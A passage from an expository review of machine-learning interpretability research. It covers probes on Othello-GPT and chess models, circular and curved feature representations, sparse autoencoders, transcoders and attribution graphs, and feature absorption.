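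The 2021 version describes the method's weaknesses in detail. No set score determines whether a concept counts as present. As with beaks and heads, a probe may detect something that merely occurs alongside the concept. Limiting the number of weights in the probe can also understate how much the network represents. If the network represents a queen's vulnerability at the square the queen occupies, a sparse probe may use only the squares where queens are most often vulnerable. For partly subjective concepts, such as threats, a low score may mean that the network evaluates threats differently from Stockfish, rather than that it doesn't represent them.

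The study did not include interventions on the concepts, so it did not show that the network uses them. Chess makes clean interventions difficult. For example, moving a pinned queen out of danger puts the king in check, so one concept cannot change without the other. Editing the activations directly would avoid this problem, but it carries the usual risk of putting the network in an unnatural state.

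### Asking about the wrong colours

Othello is a game played with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After it trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorising games could not explain this accuracy, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible first moves did almost as well on a test that included such games.

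The team then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, hardly better than the 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra non-linear layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The team concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the player labels, compared with 75% for black and white.

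The difference comes from the alternation of turns. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The colour of the disc is the product $m \times t$, with +1 meaning black:

| Current player ($t$) | Disc belongs to ($m$) | Colour ($m \times t$) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | current player (+1) | black (+1) |
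| Black (+1) | opponent (−1) | white (−1) |
| White (−1) | current player (+1) | white (−1) |
| White (−1) | opponent (−1) | black (+1) |

Suppose the network stores $m$ and $t$ along two directions. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, $w_1m + w_2t + b$. To recover the colour, this sum would have to be positive in both "black" rows and negative in both "white" rows. Adding the sums for the two black rows cancels $m$ and $t$ and leaves $2b$, so $b$ would have to be positive. Adding the sums for the two white rows also leaves $2b$, so $b$ would also have to be negative, which is impossible. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by multiplying $m$ and $t$.

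*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains why ownership is the more natural way to encode the discs. The network predicts moves for both sides in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the current player and which belong to the opponent. The study found the linear encoding even in a single-layer model.

Interventions showed that the network uses this code. Li and colleagues had repeatedly adjusted activations until their non-linear probe reported a changed board. Nanda and colleagues instead added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.10 mistakes, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. Li and colleagues' more complicated method averaged 0.12.

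The network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. Late in the game, the network often identified the legal moves before the layer where probes could read the complete board. It may use a shortcut for nearly full boards, although changing the board representation still changed its late-game predictions.

Later work has mostly supported the original finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence that these models learn the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the accepted account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

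Garg's floor strengthens the case for the ownership labels. The floor is the accuracy of a predictor that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips. When the labels are black, white and empty, this predictor gets 80% of squares right, while the linear probe gets only 74%. The probe for ownership gets 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between its own floor and perfect accuracy, so the activations linearly encode the effects of flips.

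The first linear probes missed a concept that every Othello player has. The researchers fully understood the game and had correct labels for every square, but they trained the probes on categories that the network did not use. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that a concept is absent.

### Circles and curves

Some features do not fit on a single direction, however well people choose the labels. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when a feature needs several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that vary independently or are never active together. For example, a place's latitude and longitude might vary independently, while features for different dog breeds might never be active together. A circle splits in neither way, and its two coordinates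 depend on each other, since a point at its far right must have a vertical position near zero.

The team grouped similar SAE features and looked at the shape of the activations that each group reconstructed. In the language model GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. The days and the months did so in Mistral 7B too. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

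In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that three language models represent the days of the week as seven separate states. The gaps between the days on the circle did not represent times in between, such as late on Monday evening. When the researchers moved an early activation steadily around the circle in Llama-3.1-8B, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days.

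The gaps between days on the circle did not represent the time of day. Mentioning an hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The gaps did not represent uncertainty either. When a sentence left open which of two days it meant, activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed lined up with one of the two days.

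Days are discrete, so other curves may behave differently. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that found Llama can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle but still do arithmetic on them using ordinary base-10 addition.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, uses a curve to decide where to break lines in text with a fixed width. If the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, "tin" fits but "aluminum" does not. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters are already on the line, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is.

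A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an $R^2$ of 0.985. However, the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A researcher who used only the probe might have named its direction "characters in this line" and missed the curve. Removing those six dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where a new line should begin. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

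A single direction would not be enough to represent the character count. With 150 counts along one direction, neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart unless the largest counts had very large activations. The model would also struggle to compare the count with the line width. Attention compares two vectors by taking their dot product, which in one dimension is ordinary multiplication. A count of 45 on a 50-character line gives 2,250, and so does a count of 30 on a 75-character line, although the first line has 5 characters left and the second has 45.

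On a curve, the model can rotate one quantity to line up with the other. In a simplified version, a count of $i$ sits at angle $i\alpha$ on a circle and a width of $k$ at angle $k\alpha$. If an attention head rotates the count by a further $\varepsilon\alpha$, the dot product is

$$\cos\big((k - i - \varepsilon)\alpha\big)$$

Within the relevant range, this is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line's width. The team found several attention heads that work this way with different offsets. Together they give the model a precise estimate of the space left.

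### One name per direction

A curve causes trouble for anyone who wants to give each direction a name. Place the seven days evenly around a circle, with Monday at the far right. Their horizontal positions are:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

A probe for "Monday" would work perfectly with a threshold of 0.8. Six more probes would find the other days, but someone using all seven could easily miss that the days are arranged in order. The horizontal direction also gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, so "Monday" is a poor name for it. The whole plane represents the day of the week, and each day is a position in that plane.

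Researchers can describe the line-counting curve as a whole or as a list of separate features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features that cover it in overlapping stretches, one active at around 35 to 55 characters and another at around 45 to 65. Each has a reasonable name, but someone reading the ten names would still have to notice that they describe one quantity. The curve is a shorter description and makes the rotation visible. But to draw it, the team had to know that the quantity was a character count, so that they could average the activations for each value. When nobody knows the underlying variable, researchers may have only the list of features, and its usefulness depends partly on how SAEs break up such curves.

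Gurnee and colleagues had started with probes and made little progress. In hindsight, they had probed for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. The dictionary features led them to the right quantities.

### When human concepts conflict with a model's

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a warning sign that the current labels are inadequate, which would make it easier to choose better ones. Its example is someone who believes the Earth is flat and tracks a traveller by the distances to the North and South Poles. Normally one distance grows as the other shrinks. If the traveller goes underground, both can shrink together, because surfaces nearer the centre of the Earth are smaller. Depth, the concept this person is missing, disrupts the expected relationship between the two known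 concepts.

The method compares three directions in a model's activation space. Two come from a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts chosen by people and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. The third is a dictionary feature from an SAE. Let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity between the two known concepts, and let $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ be their similarities to dictionary feature $j$. The three are frustrated if

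$$\text{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \text{sign}(S_{1j} \times S_{2j})$$

Suppose two known concepts have a similarity of −0.6 to each other, and similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 to a dictionary feature. The product of the last two is +0.2, which is positive, while the similarity between the concepts is negative. The size of the product, 0.2, measures the strength of this conflict. The score for a pair of concepts is the largest such value across the features in the dictionary.

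Ordinary cosine similarity treats all directions in the activation space alike, including those that have nothing to do with the outcome. Parisini and colleagues therefore train a separate classifier with no restriction to human concepts, and they weight directions by how strongly they affect its prediction. The similarity between directions $q$ and $d$ starts from $q^{T}Fd$, where $F$ is the average of

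$$p(1-p)\,gg^{T}$$

over examples about which the classifier is unsure. Here $p$ is the predicted probability and $g$ shows how the classifier's output, before its conversion to a probability, responds to small changes in the activation. Dividing by the lengths of $q$ and $d$, measured in the same weighted way, puts the result between −1 and 1.

In simulations of a flat and a round Earth, the weighted score was higher for the round one, while a score based on cosine similarity did not distinguish between them. In 600 synthetic datasets, frustration made the concept bottleneck model less accurate and distorted the relationships between its concepts. The unrestricted classifier did equally well whether the hidden concepts opposed or reinforced the known ones, so the outcome had not become harder to predict.

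The team also tested two real tasks: telling gulls from terns in photographs and spotting sarcasm in news headlines. In the sarcasm task, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the hidden concept was the intensity of the sentiment. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both rise with intensity. In both tasks, the conflict between the two known concepts shrank when the team added the hidden one to the model.

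This is modest evidence. The difference in each task only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0488), across ten rounds of cross-validation that reused much of the same training data. The team also knew the missing concept beforehand, having picked it because its correlations had the right signs, so they did not use the score to discover a concept missing from their list. Frustration is a sign that a two-concept account leaves out something relevant to the outcome. It is not strictly a contradiction, since the three sentiment concepts do correlate in this way.

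### The need for a label

A probe cannot by itself find a concept that nobody has named, because somebody has to supply the labels. This is a serious limitation when looking for concepts that only the machine has. McGrath and colleagues could test AlphaZero for every idea they could program, but they had no labels for the unexplained factors in its later blocks. The limitation matters less when checking a model for known biology, as with probes on Pleiades, a model trained on epigenetic data.

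Probes can still indicate where to look. The 12 chess positions showed that a probe's errors can have a common cause, and a frustrated pair of concepts points to the dictionary feature that conflicts with it most. People could see at once that a queen was about to be captured in the chess positions, but someone would still have to work out what the dictionary feature represents.

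## Searching for features without labels

Without labels, a researcher can still look for structure in the activations. Clustering, an older method, groups similar activations. It puts each activation in only one group, even though a single photograph can show a beak, a branch and water. Matrix factorisation lets several patterns combine in one activation, but McGrath and colleagues used only a few dozen patterns for each block when they tried it on AlphaZero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have many thousands of patterns in total, as long as each activation uses only a few.

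### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, one for each entry in the dictionary, and a sparsity rule sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. In essentially the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the two steps are

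$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $f$ is the list of strengths, $\sigma$ is the sparsity rule and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constants. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ over a large set of activations.

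Take the activation (3, 2, 0.1) and a dictionary of four directions, one more than the space has dimensions. To keep the arithmetic short, let the encoder's weights equal the directions and let all the constants be zero. Each raw strength is then a dot product:

| Entry | Direction | Raw strength | Strength after keeping the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2.00 | 2 |
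| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.88 | 0 |

The sparsity rule here is top-k, which keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 2, the decoder returns (3, 2, 0), and the squared error is 0.01. Entry 4 had a high raw strength mainly because its direction overlaps with entry 1's. If the rule had kept all four entries, the decoder would have counted some of the activation twice and returned about (4.13, 2, 1.60), with a squared error of 3.53.

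An older rule adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths, to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

This penalty encourages the encoder to set strengths to zero, but it also makes the remaining ones too small. With $\lambda = 1$, strengths of 3 and 2 give a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 5, for a total of 5.01. Lowering them to 2.5 and 1.5 raises the squared error to 0.51 but reduces the total to 4.51. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) gives this "shrinkage" as a reason to prefer top-k. McDougall and colleagues mostly use a third rule, JumpReLU, which gives each entry its own threshold, sets strengths below it to zero, and leaves the rest unchanged. The penalty depends on how many entries are active, so shrinking strengths that stay above their thresholds doesn't reduce it.

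The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. A larger one can rebuild activations more accurately, but it may split a broad feature into several narrow ones.

The basic training procedure doesn't test whether the language model uses the directions. McDougall and colleagues therefore trained some of their SAEs further, putting the rebuilt activations back into the language model and penalising changes in its predictions. This favours directions that affect the model's output.

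### What the dictionaries contain

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) traces the recent wave of research to 2023, when two groups, one of them at Anthropic, found understandable features in small language models, including ones for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One dictionary feature tracked the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic manipulated this feature to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into its answers.

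Researchers who can't afford to train such dictionaries can now download them. Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 family of language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs for three places in every layer, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million entries. For some settings, it includes SAEs trained from different random seeds, so outsiders can check which features recur across seeds. Google DeepMind (2025) suggests using the release to study cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal state. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring dictionary features, now also lists newer models such as Gemma 4 31B.

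A general dictionary covers everything that helps rebuild activations, which may include little of what makes a model exceptionally good at a task. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) tried to find features related to planning in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Each training example paired a position from a strong line of play with one from a weaker line from the same starting point. Poupart divided the dictionary into "common" and "differentiating" entries. Training pushed common entries to be equally active in both positions and discouraged differentiating entries from being active in both.

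One feature seemed to track safe squares for the king, and another threats by rooks. Poupart picked these examples by hand, and both ideas are familiar to chess players. Dividing the dictionary into differentiating and common entries also did little to isolate planning. A classifier trained to separate strong lines of play from weak ones scored 0.57 with the differentiating entries and 0.54 with the common ones on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

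### Musical patterns without standard names

A dictionary learned from a music model can be compared with centuries of music theory, but listeners also hear patterns that the theory does not describe. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) trained SAEs on two versions of MusicGen, a transformer that generates music, using about 160,000 clips, most around ten seconds long. Each activation in the larger version has 2,048 numbers, and the largest dictionaries for it had 65,536 entries.

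The team discarded features that were active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of the test clips. That left 4,697 features across all the dictionaries, but half of them came from a single dictionary and only 170 from the smaller version of MusicGen. The total therefore depends heavily on the settings and is not a count of the musical concepts in the model.

Many features matched established categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord, rock guitar solos and hardstyle techno. Others were coherent but had no standard name. One responded to electronic beeps and glitches, another to a single sustained note on any instrument, and a third to wavering, bell-like sounds. A fourth responded to sentimental pop piano with the rigid timing and flat dynamics of computer-sequenced music.

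Singh and colleagues present these as patterns that lack clear counterparts in theory or language, but people may already have had the concepts. The team named the examples in ordinary English, and many listeners would recognise the piano style from its description. Such features may help music theorists find gaps in their vocabulary, but the team did not test whether theorists learned anything new from them.

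Three dictionaries with different settings each found a "distorted rock" feature at the same layer, which is some evidence that the search was reliable. The evidence that MusicGen uses the features is mixed. The team steered the larger version by adding one feature's direction at full strength while the model generated a simple melody. According to an automatic measure of similarity, this made the music more like the feature's top examples for only 15% to 35% of features, depending on the dictionary.

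In a listening test, ten people heard an example of a feature and tried to match it to one of three clips: one unsteered, one steered in a random direction and one steered with the feature. They chose the clip steered with the feature 66 times out of 100, about twice as often as expected by chance. The test used only the 50 features that steered best, so it shows that some features have audible effects, but not how common such features are.

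*From Isolated Feature to Orbits* criticizes such studies for examining features one at a time and overlooking the relations between them. For example, seven separate probes for the days of the week would miss how the days relate to each other.

### Tracing one feature to the next

An SAE lists the features at one point in a network, but it does not show how they produce the features in later layers. The main obstacle is the MLP in each layer, which is non-linear, so one feature's effect on the MLP's output depends on which other features are active.

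A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that imitates an MLP. It reads the MLP's input, converts it to a few active features and uses them to predict the MLP's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used *cross-layer* transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

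$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

where $a_k$ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer $k$, and $W_{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions they write to layer $\ell$.

Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a "replacement model" made of features that people can inspect. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The team had excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy prompts, where the original gave its top token a probability of at least 80%.

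Because the copy is wrong half the time, the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They add back the transcoder's errors as separate, unexplained terms, and freeze the attention patterns and some rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may still compute it differently.

With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

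$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight connecting the two. A source with strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. The target becomes active if its contributions add up to more than its threshold.

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows running from the prompt, through the features, to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group related features by hand to make the diagram readable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate some of this grouping. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows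 what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved.

### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

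The graph showed both a two-step route and a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital. Those features and the Texas features together activated features for saying "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

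They then identified the features for California using a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

This case has more support than a successful swap alone, which can mislead, as the parasite features showed. The team named and grouped the features before measuring any effects, and suppressing different groups changed the answer in different, predictable ways. The way they carried out the interventions guaranteed some of the agreement inside the network, so they relied mostly on the model's answers.

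*ADAG* (2026) repeated the example on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a group of features labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer, with a probability of 93%. When the "Dallas Texas" group was steered, "Austin" remained the most likely answer, but its probability fell to 53%, compared with about 95% when several less relevant groups were steered.

Texas is a familiar concept, but the researchers did not know beforehand whether Claude used it as a step toward the answer. They made another graph after asking the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing them changed how that line ended. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

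These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

### Finding concepts and acting on them

Despite these results, SAEs have often done worse than simpler methods in large comparisons. A probe on the original activations usually detects a given concept in a text at least as well as an SAE does. Prompting a model to talk about a given concept also works better than using an SAE to make it do so. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

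Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these comparisons tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In each one, the researcher names a concept in advance and then tries to detect or produce it. An SAE helps little there because its reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation. The couplet task was different because the researchers wanted to know which concepts were active and could not list them beforehand. An SAE provides a list long enough to include unexpected answers and short enough to search.

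They add that errors matter less when the aim is discovery. Suppose a dictionary feature suggests that headlines about surprise get more clicks, but the feature misses half of those headlines. A researcher can label the headlines directly and check the claim without the SAE. If the feature were used as a detector, missing half the headlines would make the results wrong.

The distinction explains many of the results, but not all. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) also used SAEs to look for misleading correlations and poor-quality data, which is closer to discovery. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods without them achieved similar results. Judging SAEs therefore requires comparing them with other ways of generating candidates, as well as looking at the examples they find.

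The argument has also softened since the first version, from 2025, whose title advised against using SAEs to act on known concepts. The 2026 version drops that advice and acknowledges a growing number of positive results on such tasks.

### Generating hypotheses from text

The most direct comparison comes from social science. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for finding which properties of a text predict an outcome. One of the datasets came from Upworthy, a website that showed different readers different headlines for the same article, and the goal was to find what made one headline get more clicks than another.

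The method starts by training an SAE on the headlines' vectors from an embedding model. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had done this with the abstracts of scientific papers. Next, a regression with an L1 penalty picks out a few of the SAE's features that predict clicks. For each chosen feature, a language model compares texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. Each description is a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning being surprised or shocked get more clicks.

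The regression selects features, but the researcher wants to use the descriptions. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much this substitution can cost. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, ignoring its sign. For an outcome between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\text{description}) - S(\text{feature})| \le \varepsilon$$

The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on two rates, which are how often the feature is active when the description fits and how often the description fits when the feature is active. It equals the difference between 1 and the lower rate, divided by either the share of texts where the feature is inactive or the share where the description doesn't fit, whichever is smaller. For example, if a feature has an $S$ of 0.30, the lower rate is 0.85 and the smaller share is 0.95, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16,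 so the description must have an $S$ of at least 0.14.

The team generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: the headlines, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches in the US Congress labelled by party. A language model then checked which held-out texts matched each hypothesis. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant when tested together with the others for the same dataset. Three competing methods produced 24, 23 and 20 significant hypotheses. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 to run, compared with $11 and $70 for the two competing methods that relied heavily on language models to propose and check hypotheses.

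The individual effects were modest. Headlines that mentioned surprise, for example, beat the alternative headline 16 percentage points more often than those that didn't. These results are also correlations. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers account for other variables, such as a speech's topic or period. Otherwise, a phrase that Republicans use more in debates on tax and Democrats use more in debates on war might seem unrelated to party.

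Other researchers have used similar methods to study AI-written text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for differences between the answers of models such as Grok-4 and GPT-5, including how often they offer further help. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used dictionary features to find signs that AI wrote a text.

### New to people or missing from a list

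Movva and colleagues checked whether their hypotheses added anything to earlier research. For the speeches, they generated a larger set of 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Of those 33, 28 still helped to predict the speaker's party when used alongside 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other. Adding the hypotheses to the phrases raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.74. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random speech from one party above a random speech from the other, and guessing gives 0.5.

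The new hypotheses were also easier to interpret. The earlier study had linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats, without showing whether Democrats were praising or attacking the companies. The matching new hypothesis was that Democrats criticise them.

These findings were new to the literature on those datasets, but they involved concepts people already understood, such as surprise or criticism of an oil company. Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it as the answer to their question, even if they fully understand it once they see it. Schut and colleagues' terms would place such a concept in the overlap between human and machine knowledge, M∩H.

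A regression on the click data found the link between surprise and clicks. The embedding model only helped supply the candidate concepts, and it need not have represented anything about what readers click on. So the link isn't evidence of machine-only knowledge, even though Schut and colleagues count new connections between old concepts as such knowledge.

HypotheSAEs is also poorly suited to finding concepts that people have no words for. A language model describes each feature, and the description then has to predict the outcome in new texts. A feature that predicts the outcome well but has no accurate description would fail this test, whether it was a jumble of unrelated things or a useful idea without a name. Someone looking for concepts that only machines have might do better to start with those rejected features.

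### A model with concepts built in

SAEs and transcoders approximate a model after training, whereas Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, has concepts built in from the start. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) presents this design as a way to avoid the ambiguity of searching through a finished model's activations.

Steerling divides its internal representation into three parts. The first contains about 33,000 concepts that the developers labelled for training, the second contains about 100,000 that the model learned without labels, and the third contains whatever is left over. According to the company's announcement, *Steerling-8B*, the concepts affect the scores for possible next tokens linearly. Anyone with access to the model can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a prediction and change that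 contribution without retraining.

Guide Labs interprets an unlabelled concept by looking at which tokens it makes more likely. One concept favours British spellings, another covers words for "you" in six languages, and others respond to typing errors and broken characters. All of these examples are familiar to people, but the company describes such concepts as novel because it never trained the model to learn them. Most labelled concepts scored around 0.35 to 0.45 on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, while most unlabelled ones scored around 0.20 to 0.30. A language model rated the two groups as similarly clear and useful.

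This design determines which set of concepts the model calculates with, which an SAE can only estimate. A second training run might still produce a different set of 100,000 unlabelled concepts. A forum post with the same title as the announcement also raises the concern that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. The linear calculation partly addresses this, because changing a concept's strength changes the scores. But a concept labelled "British spelling" might also respond to something else, and the network that calculates its strength could be as hard to understand as any other.

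## Tests of whether dictionary features are real units

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active entries, and its dictionary can do this even if it divides the model's features in the wrong places.

In *feature splitting*, several narrow entries replace a broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate entries for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, which may be the feature that matters to the model's behaviour. In *feature composition*, one entry stands for a combination, such as "red triangle", in place of separate entries for "red" and "triangle". In *feature absorption*, a broad entry remains but stops responding to some of its cases because narrower entries respond to them instead. Absorption is easy to miss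 because the broad entry's strongest examples still look right.

### How "starts with S" loses its snakes

Suppose a model stores "starts with S" along the direction (1, 0) and "snake" along (0, 1), and "snake" makes up 10% of the S-words in the training text. The activation for "snake" is (1, 1), and the activation for every other S-word is (1, 0). Two different dictionaries can rebuild all of these activations exactly:

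| | Separate entries | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "starts with S" entry | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the "snake" entry | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Strengths on "snake" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Strengths on other S-words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Average number of active entries on S-words | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Average L1 penalty on S-words | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| Share of S-words that the "starts with S" entry detects | 100% | 90% |

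The second dictionary includes "starts with S" in the "snake" entry. Each "snake" then activates one entry instead of two, so the average number of active entries falls from 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 to 1.0. The reconstruction is equally good and the L1 penalty is lower, but the "starts with S" entry now misses 10% of its cases.

Sparsity identified the correct axes when each input contained just one of two concepts. Here it favours the wrong ones, because "snake" never appears without "starts with S". The recovery theorem for atomic features excluded such cases by assuming that, for any two atoms, each sometimes appears without the other.

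No person uses the category "words that start with S, except snake", so someone looking for machine-only concepts could mistake it for one, even though the SAE created the exception.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, produced absorption in a simulation with four features and an SAE with four entries. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made the second feature active only when the first was. The first feature's entry stopped responding whenever the second feature was present, and the second feature's entry became a mixture of both features' directions. The other two features were unaffected.

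### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in real language models, using a task with known answers. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations for the words and found the dictionary entry in Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, that best matched the probe. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs classified first letters as well as the probes did.

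One entry in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on the word "short", which the probe classified correctly. An entry for "short" was active instead. That entry pointed about a fifth as far along the probe's direction as the first entry, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

Ablation showed that the model used the part of the "short" entry that carried the first letter. Removing the entry reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other entry did. When the team first took the probe's direction out of the entry, removing the rest had no significant effect.

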